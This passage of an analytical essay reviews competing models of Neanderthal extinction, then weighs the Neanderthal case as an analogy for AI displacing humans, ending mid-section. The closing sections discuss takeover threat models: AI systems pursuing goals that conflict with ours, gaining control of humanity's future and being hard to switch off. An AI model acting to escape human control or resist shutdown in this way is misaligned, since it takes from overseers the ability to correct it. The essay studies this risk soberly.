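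The archaeological dates give an overlap of 2,600 to 7,000 years. To go from 1 to 99 per cent of the combined population in that time, *Homo sapiens* needed a growth advantage of about 3 to 9 per cent per generation. This assumes that the advantage was constant and that no further migrants arrived, since migration would have reduced the advantage needed.

An advantage of this size would barely show in the fossils. The anthropologist Erik Trinkaus found that about the same proportion of adults died before the age of 40 in both populations, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Longevity unlikely to have aided early modern humans*. This counts against a large advantage in adult survival. But he would have needed about 6,000 skeletons from each population to reliably tell 50 per cent from 52.5 per cent. The comparison also leaves out births and the deaths of children, where a small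 difference could have been just as decisive. In a simulation described in Popular Archaeology's *Declining fertility rates may explain Neanderthal extinction, suggests new model*, the Neanderthals died out within 4,000 years when their fertility fell by 8 per cent. Competition, inbreeding or cold could each have caused such a fall.

Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, instead examined how a competitive advantage would affect the geographic pattern of replacement. They simulated a row of 100 bands, with Neanderthals at one end and *Homo sapiens* at the other. When a band at the border dies out, its two neighbours compete for the vacant place. If *Homo sapiens* wins 52 per cent of these contests instead of 50, it almost always takes over the whole row. If it wins 55 per cent, replacement is about five times as fast as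 with no advantage, and the Neanderthals rarely advance past the original border.

Neanderthals lived in parts of the Levant that *Homo sapiens* had occupied before them. This is hard to reconcile with *Homo sapiens* always having had an advantage, but it happened long before the final replacement. In Europe after 45,000 years ago, the border between the two seems to have moved mostly into Neanderthal territory, as expected if *Homo sapiens* had an advantage, though the dates are too rough to rule out smaller reversals.

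### How culture could decide the outcome

A population's competitive advantage can come from its culture and need not be inborn. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) builds on a 2016 model by William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki in which larger populations produce more inventions, and inventions let the same land support more people. Each population can therefore settle into one of two stable states, either large with a rich culture or small with a poor one. In this model, a small group with a rich culture can replace a much larger population with a poor one.

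For example, suppose that a region can support 100 people with a poor toolkit or 200 with a rich one, and that each *Homo sapiens* takes up 0.6 of the room a Neanderthal would. Once there are 200 *Homo sapiens*, they take up room for 120 Neanderthals. The region only had room for 100, so the Neanderthals disappear. If each newcomer took up only 0.4 of a Neanderthal's room, they would take up room for 80, and some Neanderthals would survive. *Homo sapiens* could replace the Neanderthals in this way even if the two populations had the same abilities, because its history had left it with better tools.

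Wakano and colleagues added geography, and in their version *Homo sapiens* often spreads in two waves. The first wave is sparse and has few skilled toolmakers, so archaeologists would find it hard to detect. The second comes when the newcomers' culture improves and their numbers rise. The two populations coexist for a long time over wide areas unless their niches are almost identical. This fits the long overlap on the Danube, and the sparse first wave might explain some of the early arrivals that left so little behind.

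The theory also predicts that people advance more slowly into land that competitors occupy. *Homo sapiens* spread from the Levant into Europe at an estimated 0.4 to 0.5 kilometres a year, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 when people later resettled land that the last ice age had emptied. The first range is at the low end of the second, as predicted, but they overlap too much to give the theory more than weak support.

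The model leaves out interbreeding and doesn't let Neanderthals copy their neighbours' tools. Such copying would have reduced the newcomers' advantage over the thousands of years of contact. The model also assumes the cultural difference, so Gilpin and his co-authors showed that a small group with a better culture could win, but not that *Homo sapiens* had a better culture.

The climate physicist Axel Timmermann compared several causes in a single simulation. His *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020) models Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* as they migrate, compete and interbreed through the rapid climate changes of the last ice age. He varied the assumptions and got a realistic extinction only when he made *Homo sapiens* considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate change was not a major driver overall, though it was important in some regions,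 especially northern Europe.

This is the most direct comparison of competition with climate, but Timmermann assumed the superior food-gathering in his model rather than measuring it. His simulated Neanderthals disappeared at the right time only with a better competitor. In other models, they die out without one. The cause is chance and repeated migration in Kolodny and Feldman's *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (2017), and the risks of having a small population in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019), by Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues.

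Timmermann's summaries also differ in how much they claim. *Simulating Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann 2020), a conference abstract, gave abrupt climate change "no discernible role", which is a stronger claim than the published article makes. In a press release from his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, he called the Neanderthal extinction the first major extinction that our species caused. The article supports that claim only if one already accepts the advantage he assumed.

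### What the advantage might have been

Larger social networks are perhaps the most promising candidate. People in a larger network hear of more inventions, can get help in a bad year and can find partners who are not close relatives. Genetic evidence supports the idea that Neanderthals had small networks. Their genomes show general signs of inbreeding, and one published in 2024, from a late Neanderthal at Grotte Mandrin, came from a lineage that seems to have been cut off from other Neanderthals for about 50,000 years. The evidence for *Homo sapiens* fits less well. Genomes from Sunghir in Russia show that people there avoided close relatives as partners even though they lived in small groups. However, they lived about 34,000 years ago, after the Neanderthals had gone. The people of Ranis, who lived at the same time as Neanderthals, also belonged to a small and isolated population.

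*Homo sapiens* could have used the networks for trade. In 2005, the economists Richard Horan, Erwin Bulte and Jason Shogren argued that *Homo sapiens* might have outcompeted Neanderthals by specialising and exchanging goods, even if Neanderthals were the better hunters. If the best hunters hunt while others make clothes and weapons, the whole group can have more of everything. *Homo sapiens* sites contain shells and stone from hundreds of kilometres away, whereas most of the stone at Neanderthal sites is local. But people may have carried the shells that far themselves, so distance alone doesn't prove trade, and much of the evidence dates from after the Neanderthals died out.

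*Homo sapiens* may have had better weapons, an advantage that is easier to look for. Archaeologists have found no unambiguous long-range weapons made by Neanderthals, according to Live Science, while *Homo sapiens* could make projectiles. Hunters who can kill a horse from a distance get hurt less often and can hunt in more places. But wooden weapons rarely survive, and nobody knows how much more food projectiles brought in. Another possible advantage, which the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer raised in an interview with National Geographic, is that needles and tailored clothing would have kept more infants alive in the cold. But the oldest eyed needles found in western Europe date from many thousands of years after the Neanderthals disappeared.

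Another proposal is that *Homo sapiens* ate a wider range of foods and so could cope when one ran short. This fits poorly with the diet studies, because similar diets would have increased competition between the two populations but left less room for an advantage in diet. An argument for competition that relies on Fabre and colleagues therefore needs a different advantage, such as catching the same animals more efficiently.

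Claims about intelligence require the most inference. Researchers have grown small clumps of brain tissue with Neanderthal versions of certain genes and found that the neurons form fewer connections. To connect this finding to extinction, one has to assume that whole brains differed in the same way, that the difference made Neanderthals think more slowly, and that slower thinking meant less food. Wakano and colleagues report that the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks see no substantial cognitive or technological differences in the archaeological record, and think that *Homo sapiens* overwhelmed the Neanderthals by sheer numbers. But the larger numbers would themselves need an explanation, and one possibility is better food-gathering.

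### The argument from timing

The best evidence for competition is still the timing. The Neanderthals nearly died out about 135,000 and 100,000 years ago and recovered both times, but they did not recover after *Homo sapiens* had settled in Europe. Wakano and colleagues cite evidence that, at least in Germany, the Neanderthal population may have been at its largest just before *Homo sapiens* arrived. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* instead describes a population that was already shrinking, even though the territory that suited it stayed the same size or grew. If that is right, the Neanderthals were already declining for reasons unrelated to competition when *Homo sapiens* arrived.

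Timing also can't distinguish between the ways *Homo sapiens* might have displaced the Neanderthals. When another group of researchers concluded that a volcanic eruption had not killed the Neanderthals and that *Homo sapiens* probably had, the evolutionary biologist Clive Finlayson objected in Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?* that this was "the default argument", and asked them to show it. His objection also applies to Banks and colleagues, who infer competition mostly by ruling out climate. *Homo sapiens* could have spread diseases, although there is no genetic evidence of this so far, isolated Neanderthal groups by occupying the land between them, or absorbed them through interbreeding. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* likely contributed to the extinction, and competition for food is a plausible mechanism. But no one has yet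 measured the advantage of 3 to 9 per cent per generation that competition alone would have required.

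## Explaining the disappearance of the Neanderthals without a better competitor

*Homo sapiens* could have replaced the Neanderthals without being better at anything. Several models published since 2017 show how chance, interbreeding, a small population or a slight shortage of births might have been enough to make the Neanderthals disappear. If one of these models is right, their disappearance is not an example of competitive displacement.

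### Chance and one-way migration

*Neutral drift* is change in the relative sizes of populations through chance alone. Kolodny and Feldman modelled Europe and the Levant as a fixed number of territories, each with room for one band. At first all the bands are Neanderthal. At each step, one band dies out at random, and a copy of another band takes its place. Bands of *Homo sapiens* occasionally arrive from Africa and can also take an empty territory. The two populations compete for territory, but neither has an advantage.

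Suppose there are ten territories, and one *Homo sapiens* band has settled among nine Neanderthal bands. After enough deaths and replacements, all the bands will descend from one of these ten. Since the bands are equally good, *Homo sapiens* has a 10 per cent chance of taking over and otherwise vanishes. If it vanishes, all the territories are Neanderthal again, and the next *Homo sapiens* band to settle has the same chance. The chance that the Neanderthals outlast k such attempts is 0.9^k, which is 48 per cent after 7 attempts, 10 per cent after 22 and 1 per cent after 44. A *Homo sapiens* takeover is permanent, because there are no Neanderthals elsewhere who could resettle Europe.

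Kolodny and Feldman simulated populations of N bands, with N between 10 and 500 and a new band arriving from Africa every ten steps on average. Each arrival has a 1/N chance of finding a place, and its line then has about a 1/N chance of taking over, so the average time to replacement grows roughly with N². With 100 bands, the successful line would take about 100,000 steps to arrive. If each territory changed hands once a century, each step would last a year and the wait would be 100,000 years, which fits the long history of *Homo sapiens* arrivals that did not lead to replacement.

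To test the model, they measured how long both populations made up at least a tenth of the total and compared this with an archaeological overlap of 12,000 years. They would reject drift only if the real replacement was faster than 95 per cent of the simulated ones. With 100 bands of 50 people, this would happen only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years.

Current dates suggest a shorter overlap in Europe, of 2,600 to 7,000 years, which makes the test harder to pass. At one change every 500 years, a territory would change hands 24 times in 12,000 years. To fit that many changes into the shorter overlap, it would have to change hands every 110 to 290 years, or with a probability of 9 to 23 per cent per generation. Kolodny and Feldman cite rates of 2 to 30 per cent for recent traditional societies, but those were much larger groups that lived mainly by farming. Drift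 is therefore still possible, but in a narrower range of conditions, and passing the test shows only that a model is compatible with the dates.

The model's result depends heavily on migration being one-way. If Neanderthals could also have moved into Africa, and every band was equally likely to send out migrants, the odds in favour of *Homo sapiens* would be roughly the square of the ratio of the two population sizes. The odds would be even if the populations were equal, and four to one if Africa had twice as many bands. The model therefore does not explain why *Homo sapiens* was more numerous or did all the migrating, and better food-gathering may again be the reason.

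Kolodny and Feldman don't claim the two populations were identical. They point out that chance could outweigh an advantage of 1 per cent where only a few hundred people were in contact. The advantage of 3 to 9 per cent per generation that competition alone would have required is probably too large for chance to outweigh.

They also question the archaeological evidence for a cultural advantage. Before the replacement, Neanderthals and modern humans in the Levant made indistinguishable tools. The full range of new tools and art reached Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years after the Neanderthals disappeared. They suggest that the burst of invention in Europe may have resulted from modern humans' expansion and their contact with Neanderthals, in which case it could not have caused the replacement.

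### Populations too small to last

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, left *Homo sapiens* out of their model. They gave simulated Neanderthals birth and death rates based on those of recent hunter-gatherers, which made the population grow by nearly 0.8 per cent a year. They then added inbreeding, Allee effects, and random variation in births, deaths and the ratio of men to women, all of which are problems for small populations.

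An *Allee effect* is a fall in a population's growth rate as it becomes smaller or sparser. In a nearly empty region, people may struggle to find a partner, enough hunters to bring down large prey, or anyone to help with the children. The model includes only the effect on births. Its equation implies that the average time between a woman's births is

3 × (1 + A/N) years,

where N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. When A was 301, all ten simulated populations that started with 1,000 people died out. At that strength, the interval is 3.2 years in a population of 5,000, 3.9 years in one of 1,000, 4.8 years in one of 500 and 12 years in one of 100. Once deaths exceed births, each loss of people makes the next one larger.

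The table shows which problems could cause extinction at each starting population size. "Yes" means at least one of ten simulated populations died out within 10,000 years, under conditions no worse than those found among living people.

| Starting population | Inbreeding alone | Allee effects alone | Does inbreeding make Allee effects more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | No | Yes | Only at the highest estimate of its harm |
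| 500 | No | Yes | No |
| 1,000 or 5,000 | No | Yes | Not tested |

Inbreeding alone is therefore a poor explanation. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in 100 isolated bands of 50, all 100 would have had to die out, when each had perhaps a one in ten chance of doing so. Allee effects are more powerful. In a simpler version of the model without random variation, even a population of 70,000 died out if the interval between births reached 3.84 years. The average interval among living hunter-gatherer groups ranges from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

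The weak point is A, which nobody has measured for Neanderthals or for living people. Vaesen and colleagues argue that the effect needn't have been large, since the birth intervals it produces are common today. But some groups with intervals of four or five years have not died out, so an interval that long is fatal only when combined with the model's death rates.

Timing is a bigger problem. Genetic evidence suggests that the Neanderthal population was already small about 400,000 years ago, and it lasted another 360,000 years. If it had faced a constant 10 per cent risk of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only a 2 per cent chance of surviving that long. For an even chance, the risk would have to have been below 2 per cent per 10,000 years. With a risk that low, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Neanderthals had died out by bad luck within a few thousand years of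 *Homo sapiens* settling in Europe.

Vaesen and colleagues have a reasonable answer, that new bands of *Homo sapiens* would have sped up the extinction just by living between Neanderthal groups and cutting those groups off from one another. Suppose that A is 100 and a connected population of 1,000 has a birth interval of 3.3 years. If newcomers split it into ten isolated groups of 100, the interval rises to 6 years, even though nobody has died or lost any food.

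### Signs of inbreeding at El Sidrón

The best skeletal evidence of inbreeding comes from El Sidrón, a cave in Spain where 13 Neanderthals died about 49,000 years ago. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (Ríos, Kivell and colleagues, 2019) reports 17 congenital anomalies in 1,674 identified specimens, including a kneecap in three parts and several malformed wrist bones. At least four of the 13 individuals had a gap in the top neck vertebra. About 0.1 per cent of people today have such a gap at the front of the bone, and 0.7 to 3.8 per cent have one at the back. Even at a combined rate of 3.9 per cent, only about one in 800 groups of 13 unrelated people would include four or more cases.

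However, DNA had already shown that the El Sidrón Neanderthals were close kin, and a family can share an unusual trait without generations of inbreeding. The genome of one of them is better evidence of a long history of inbreeding, because short stretches where the DNA from both parents is identical make up an unusually large part of it.

It's harder to show that inbreeding helped to kill the Neanderthals. Neck clefts usually cause no symptoms today. Ríos and colleagues suggest that El Sidrón could represent the start of a collapse, but they also report that inbreeding varied between sites. A Neanderthal woman who lived in the Altai mountains in Siberia about 120,000 years ago had parents as closely related as half-siblings, yet other Neanderthals survived for another 80,000 years. A much later individual from Vindija in Croatia was no more inbred than some living peoples. These genomes don't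 suggest that inbreeding was getting worse, though two are too few to establish a trend.

Inbreeding in their small populations could also have made Neanderthals worse competitors than *Homo sapiens*. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate by the geneticists Harris and Nielsen that inbreeding left Neanderthals with at least 40 per cent lower *fitness*, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, than modern humans. If that is even roughly right, *Homo sapiens* had a far larger advantage than the 3 to 9 per cent that competition required. The simulations leave this out because they assume that Neanderthals carried no more harmful genes than people do today.

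### A slight shortage of births

The 8 per cent fall in fertility that Popular Archaeology reported comes from a model in *Living on the edge* (Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues, 2019). It affects only women aged 18 to 20, most of them having their first child, so it is smaller than it sounds. The simulated population starts with 35,000 women and girls, in three regional groups that exchange a few young adults. Birth and death rates vary at random from year to year around averages that keep the total stable. The population counts as extinct once it drops below 5,000. Each scenario ran 10,000 times.

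| Fall in fertility of women aged 18 to 20 | Intended time to extinction | Share of runs that ended in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26 per cent |
| 2.7 per cent | 10,000 years | 53 per cent |
| About 5 per cent | 6,000 years | 75 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 4,000 years | 93 per cent |

Such small changes are enough because they last a long time. A population has to decline by only 0.02 per cent a year to shrink from 35,000 to 5,000 in 10,000 years. A small rise in infant deaths has a similar effect. When Degioanni and colleagues lowered survival in the first year of life by 0.4 per cent, from 72 to about 71.7 per cent, extinction took 10,000 years, and when they lowered it by 1 per cent, it took almost 6,000. They also report that a 5 per cent reduction led to extinction in 20 years, which can't be right. At the model's survival rates, more than half of the adults would still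 be alive after 20 years even if every baby had died.

Migration mattered mainly in the east. Each year 0.5 per cent of young adults in the eastern group moved north, while only 0.1 per cent of those in the north moved east. Even without a fall in fertility, the eastern group died out in 60 per cent of runs, about twice as often as the other groups. The percentages in the table may also understate the fall in fertility in the east. According to the paper's list of inputs, young women there started with higher fertility, so theirs would have fallen by 19 per cent in the mildest scenario, rather than 2.7 per cent.

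The main weakness of this model is that its birth and death rates don't respond to population size. When a population of hunters shrinks, the survivors usually have more game each, and more of their children live. A 2.7 per cent fall in fertility might then produce a slightly smaller population rather than extinction. The extinction threshold of 5,000 is also high, because it is at the low end of estimates for the whole living Neanderthal population.

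The model doesn't identify the cause of the lower fertility, and competition is an obvious candidate. Degioanni and colleagues chose young mothers because in large mammals their fertility is among the first things to decline when food runs short. If *Homo sapiens* took some of the game, births to young Neanderthal women would probably have dropped slightly.

### Absorption through interbreeding

Neanderthals could also have disappeared as a distinct population while leaving many descendants. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, imagine Neanderthal groups of constant size that small numbers of *Homo sapiens* keep joining. Let χ be the fraction of a group's breeding adults that newcomers replace in each wave. If everyone is equally good at surviving and having children, the Neanderthal share of the group's genes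 after j waves is

q = (1 − χ)^j.

Suppose χ is 5 per cent and a wave arrives every century. The Neanderthal share falls to 95 per cent after the first wave, 49 per cent after 14 waves and 0.5 per cent after 103 waves, or about 10,300 years. By then, 99 per cent of people have two *Homo sapiens* copies of any given gene, which is the model's standard for almost complete replacement. If χ is 2 per cent, reaching that standard takes 262 waves, or about 26,200 years. Amadei and colleagues find that replacement takes 10,000 to 30,000 years if waves arrive every 50 to 150 years and χ is between 0.8 and 8 per cent.

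These times are longer than the overlap in Europe. For the replacement to finish within 2,600 to 7,000 years, newcomers would have to replace 7 to 18 per cent of every group each century, which is harder to describe as small-scale immigration. The model also assumes an endless supply of *Homo sapiens* and no migration in the other direction. As in Kolodny and Feldman's model, the pattern of migration largely determines the outcome.

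Ancient DNA is the most serious evidence against absorption. If absorption was the main cause, late Neanderthals should have had a lot of *Homo sapiens* ancestry. But the Neanderthal from Vindija, who lived near the end of the Neanderthals' existence, had only about 2 per cent, less than the Altai individual who lived tens of thousands of years earlier. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people whose DNA still looked Neanderthal by then came from rare, isolated groups. That is possible, but it would mean that geneticists happen to have sampled the exceptions. According to a SelfAwarePatterns blog post, *Maybe we wiped Neanderthals out after all* (2020), interbreeding was also only a minor contributor in Timmermann's simulation.

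### What Neanderthal DNA in living people shows

The spread of genes from one population into another through interbreeding is called *introgression*. The Neanderthal DNA in living people proves that the two populations had children together and that some of those children had descendants among *Homo sapiens*, but it doesn't prove that absorption ended the Neanderthals.

A small share of ancestry can come from very few people. If 20 Neanderthals joined a founding population of 980 *Homo sapiens* whose descendants later spread across the world, those descendants would have about 2 per cent Neanderthal ancestry, ignoring natural selection. The share would be the same if 2,000 Neanderthals had joined a population of 98,000. In the first case, nearly all Neanderthals could have died without leaving living descendants.

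A lot of absorption could also have left no trace in the DNA of living people. The early *Homo sapiens* of Ranis and Zlatý kůň have no known living descendants, so if whole Neanderthal bands had joined groups like theirs, people today would not carry those Neanderthals' genes. The DNA of living people shows only how much passed from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*, while the dilution model depends on genes going the other way, so late Neanderthal genomes are a much better test of it.

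No living man is known to carry a Neanderthal Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. Observatory's *Why Did the Neanderthal Populations Disappear?* describes a proposed explanation in which the immune systems of *Homo sapiens* mothers rejected male fetuses with Neanderthal Y chromosomes. This would have meant fewer children from interbreeding, but chance alone could explain the absence. If 2 per cent of men once carried Neanderthal Y chromosomes that gave no advantage or disadvantage, those chromosomes would have had a 98 per cent chance of eventually disappearing.

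### What palaeoanthropologists think

Experts tend to favour explanations based on the small size of the Neanderthal population. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked researchers to score the importance of possible causes of the disappearance from 0 to 6. They emailed 622 people who had recently published on Neanderthals, about 29 per cent of whom replied, and recruited others through Twitter. Of the 216 people who scored at least one cause, most were academic researchers.

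| Cause | Average score |
|---|---|
| Population size | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Social advantages of *Homo sapiens* | 3.19 |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Random variation in births, deaths and sex ratio | 3.03 |
| Epidemics | 2.76 |
| Allee effects | 2.74 |
| Economic advantages | 2.63 |
| Technological advantages | 2.60 |
| Cognitive advantages | 2.19 |
| Physical advantages | 1.51 |

On average, researchers rated demographic causes 3.41, environmental causes 3.08 and competitive advantages 2.40. They disagreed more about competition and the environment than about demography. The survey found no meaningful link between their answers and their social or political attitudes.

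The average for competition is low partly because of how the survey combined the answers. A researcher who thinks one social advantage decided everything might give it a 6 and the other four advantages a 0, for an average of 1.2. Also, "population size" doesn't rule out competition, since a small population is easier to outcompete. Only two respondents mentioned absorption, but it wasn't on the list, so they had to add it themselves.

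The ranking also puts inbreeding above Allee effects, although in simulations by Vaesen and his earlier co-authors, Allee effects could destroy populations of every size and inbreeding alone only the very smallest. About 17 per cent of respondents answered "don't know" about Allee effects. The survey is good evidence that there is no consensus on a better competitor, but weak evidence about which mechanism was responsible.

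### Observations that could separate the explanations

Since timing can't separate drift, isolation and absorption from competition, other observations have to.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral drift | *Homo sapiens* sometimes becomes common in a region and then declines | Early arrivals failed, but perhaps while still few |
| Small numbers alone | Neanderthals decline even where there are no newcomers | Gaps between the two populations in four of 16 European regions |
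| Absorption | Late Neanderthals have more and more *Homo sapiens* ancestry | About 2 per cent at Vindija |
| Competition | *Homo sapiens* advances steadily once established, and Neanderthals near them go hungry | Mostly one-way advance, but rough dates and no direct measure of hunger |

Kolodny and Feldman consider a population's rise to moderate numbers and later fall the clearest sign of drift, because an established population with a strong advantage would almost never fall back. In a version of their model where bands can expand only into neighbouring territories, a typical territory passed between the two populations 3.5 times if Europe had room for 100 bands, and 14.5 times if it had room for 500. A cave with many alternating layers would therefore support drift. Grotte Mandrin, where Neanderthals lived both before and after an early *Homo sapiens* group, provides some support, but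 one reversal thousands of years before the Neanderthals disappeared could also happen if *Homo sapiens* had an advantage. Alternation may be hard to detect, because short stays leave few remains and archaeologists may credit the tools to the wrong population.

Some of the explanations can't be separated even in principle, because they describe different parts of the same process. *Not by Demography Alone* (Currie and Meneganzin, 2022) argues that demography can't be an alternative to competition and the environment, since it is entangled with both. Something makes a population small or keeps its births too low, and that may be a cold climate or neighbours who hunt the same animals. This is a strong objection to presenting low fertility as a rival to competition, but a weaker one to neutral drift, in which neither side has an advantage.

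Each explanation also depends on a number that nobody has measured. Drift depends on how often bands replaced one another, Allee effects on A, absorption on χ, and competition on the growth advantage of *Homo sapiens*. Estimates of the Neanderthal population also differ fourteenfold, so modellers can choose from a wide range of values to make their preferred explanation fit.

A series of Neanderthal genomes from one region, from before and after *Homo sapiens* arrived, would help most in choosing between the explanations. If inbreeding had been rising long before *Homo sapiens* arrived, the population was already in trouble. If it rose only afterwards, isolation or competition would be more likely. A steady rise in *Homo sapiens* ancestry would make absorption more likely. Even with such a series, researchers could not tell whether a Neanderthal band died out because its neighbours were better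 hunters or because they had settled between it and the next band.

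## Comparing the Neanderthal case with AI point by point

People who warn about AI sometimes bring up the Neanderthals to explain why humans might be unable to switch it off. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they had good reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this. He also pointed out that a system people have come to depend on, such as the internet, is hard to switch off. This second reason fits displacement without conflict better, but it has no parallel in the Neanderthal case, because as far as anyone knows the Neanderthals never depended on *Homo sapiens*.

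### The second-species argument

Bostrom's question is part of the wider *second-species argument*, according to which people could lose control of their future once they share the world with something more capable than themselves. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls this the "gorilla problem". About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans do.

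In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) breaks the argument into four steps: people build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, those systems pursue large-scale goals on their own, the goals conflict with ours, and the systems end up controlling humanity's future. Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. Competitive displacement does not require the second or third step, since a Neanderthal band could have lost its hunting grounds to people who had no intentions towards Neanderthals.

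In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to two lines: advanced AI would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth, and that is scary. He says this is "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a simple picture of why someone might worry.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists objections to the claim that greater intelligence leads to control. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't obviously dominated them. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but doesn't control anything. Human dominance may also owe more to culture, which lets people store and share what they learn, than to individual intelligence. This last objection is less reassuring because AI systems learn from the same store of human knowledge and can copy what they learn.

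### Illustration, proof and probability

Writers use the Neanderthals for three purposes, and each requires different evidence. One is to help an audience imagine humans losing their place to something more capable. This illustration can work even if the history is wrong, as long as nobody treats it as evidence.

The Neanderthal case could also show that one population can replace another without a plan. One case is enough, but only if competition caused the replacement, which nobody has established. Park's experiments with flour beetles already show that unplanned replacement is possible, so the Neanderthal case would add only that it can happen to humans who made tools and used fire.

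Using the Neanderthals to estimate how likely AI is to displace people is the most ambitious of the three. People debating AI risk online often mix up two claims. The first is that a less capable population sometimes dies out when it lives beside a more capable one. The second is that it dies out by default, unless the more capable population shares its values. The disappearance of the Neanderthals may support the first claim, but it can't establish the second, because a single case doesn't show how often less capable populations die out.

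### The two cases side by side

| | Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | People and AI | Effect on the argument about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of needs | Much the same prey and territory | Many of the same jobs, some of the same land and energy | Weakens the case for extinction |
| Newcomer's advantage | Unmeasured; competition alone required 3 to 9 per cent per generation | Large in some tasks, perhaps growing | Strengthens it |
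| Number of residents | About 5,000 to 70,000 | About 8 billion | Weakens it |
| Newcomer's dependence on residents | None known | Almost complete today | Weakens it while dependence lasts |
| Who made whom | Neither made the other | People make AI | Weakens it |
| Foresight | Probably none | People can measure the change | Weakens it if people can act together |
| Law and property | No shared system | AI operates under human law | Weakens it while the law holds |
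| Speed | Thousands of years | Perhaps decades | Strengthens the case for lost roles more than for extinction |
| Merging | Interbreeding | Possibly brain implants | Depends on what counts as survival |

Neanderthals lived directly on what they hunted and gathered, so a band that lost a herd of reindeer to its neighbours lost its work and its food together. Relative displacement could then turn into absolute displacement within a season. A copywriter competes with AI for a job but not for food. Whether she can still buy food depends on her savings, the state and how AI affects the price of land and energy. People and AI could therefore overlap almost completely in work and only slightly in what they need to live. This weakens the comparison at the fifth premise, where the argument most needs support.

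But AI's advantage could be much larger. The 3 to 9 per cent per generation that competition alone would have required is about 0.1 to 0.4 per cent a year. If AI gained on people by 10 per cent a year, its advantage would be roughly 30 to 80 times as large, although the Neanderthal figure describes population and the AI figure might describe shares of work. The source of the advantage also matters. If *Homo sapiens* had better spears, Neanderthals could have copied them and gone on hunting, whereas a firm that adopts AI may stop employing the person who used to do the work.

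Today's human population is too large to die out in several of the ways that small populations can. The Allee effect that wiped out Vaesen and colleagues' simulated populations of 1,000 would lengthen the average interval between births by less than four seconds in a population of eight billion. But large numbers protect people much less against a steady decline. If each generation is half the size of the one before, 35,000 Neanderthals fall below one individual after 16 generations, and eight billion people, more than 200,000 times as many, do so after 33.

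The most important difference at present is probably that AI systems depend on humans. *Homo sapiens* could hunt, make tools and raise children without Neanderthals, whereas AI systems would soon stop working without people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken machines. In Lo and Zhao's model, complete dependence on humans keeps the human population from dwindling to zero. The comparison with the Neanderthals becomes closer as AI systems get better at maintaining themselves.

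### Makers, foresight and law

Neanderthals could not influence what *Homo sapiens* was like, and neither could the ancestors of gorillas, although their line also produced humans. People are creating AI knowingly, as an essay in the Taipei Times (2024) notes in its discussion of the gorilla problem. They can therefore test a system before they release it and retrain it if they dislike what they find. This is a real advantage, but mostly for the companies that build AI, since a copywriter replaced by an AI system had no more influence over it than Neanderthals had over *Homo sapiens*.

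Foresight is a second advantage the Neanderthals almost certainly lacked. Suppose *Homo sapiens* made up half of a region's population and had a growth advantage of 5 per cent per generation. Its share would have risen by about 1.25 percentage points in 25 years, too little for anyone to notice without a census. Today's governments can count jobs and data centres, and measure how much electricity the data centres use. But as the delegation game shows, knowing about a change doesn't stop it, so foresight weakens the argument only to the extent that people can use it to make agreements that hold.

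A thought experiment illustrates how law and property might change the outcome. Suppose geneticists revived the Neanderthals, made them smarter and stronger than us, and brought them up as citizens. Eventually they would be numerous enough to win a war against us, but most of them would have jobs, friends and houses that a war would put at risk, so it is hard to see why they would start one. Their values could differ from ours without making our extinction likely. But if they were better at nearly everything, they might still displace us in relative terms, ending up with most of the wealth and most of the seats in parliament. The comparison with AI is limited because the revived Neanderthals have an ordinary human upbringing and AI systems don't.

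### How speed changes the comparison

The overlap between *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals in Europe lasted about 100 to 280 generations. With a growth advantage of 10 per cent a year, AI's share would go from 1 to 99 per cent in fewer than four generations. People would have far less time to retrain, write laws or find out which remedies worked. This strengthens the argument that people could lose their roles before they manage to respond.

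AI can't speed up human generations, however. Even if each generation were half as large as the last, extinction would take 33 generations, or more than 800 years. Hunger, disease or war could wipe people out much faster, but having fewer children could not. A scenario in which AI takes over most work by 2060 and humanity peacefully disappears by 2100 therefore requires some further cause of death. A Neanderthal population of a few thousand, by contrast, could have died out in the time available through a slight shortage of births.

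Most of the differences in the table weaken the argument about AI, but counting them overstates how safe people are. Law, foresight and AI's dependence on humans could all stop protecting people at the same time if AI systems learned to run power stations and chip factories on their own, because citizens would then have less leverage over their governments.

### How the cause of the disappearance changes the verdict

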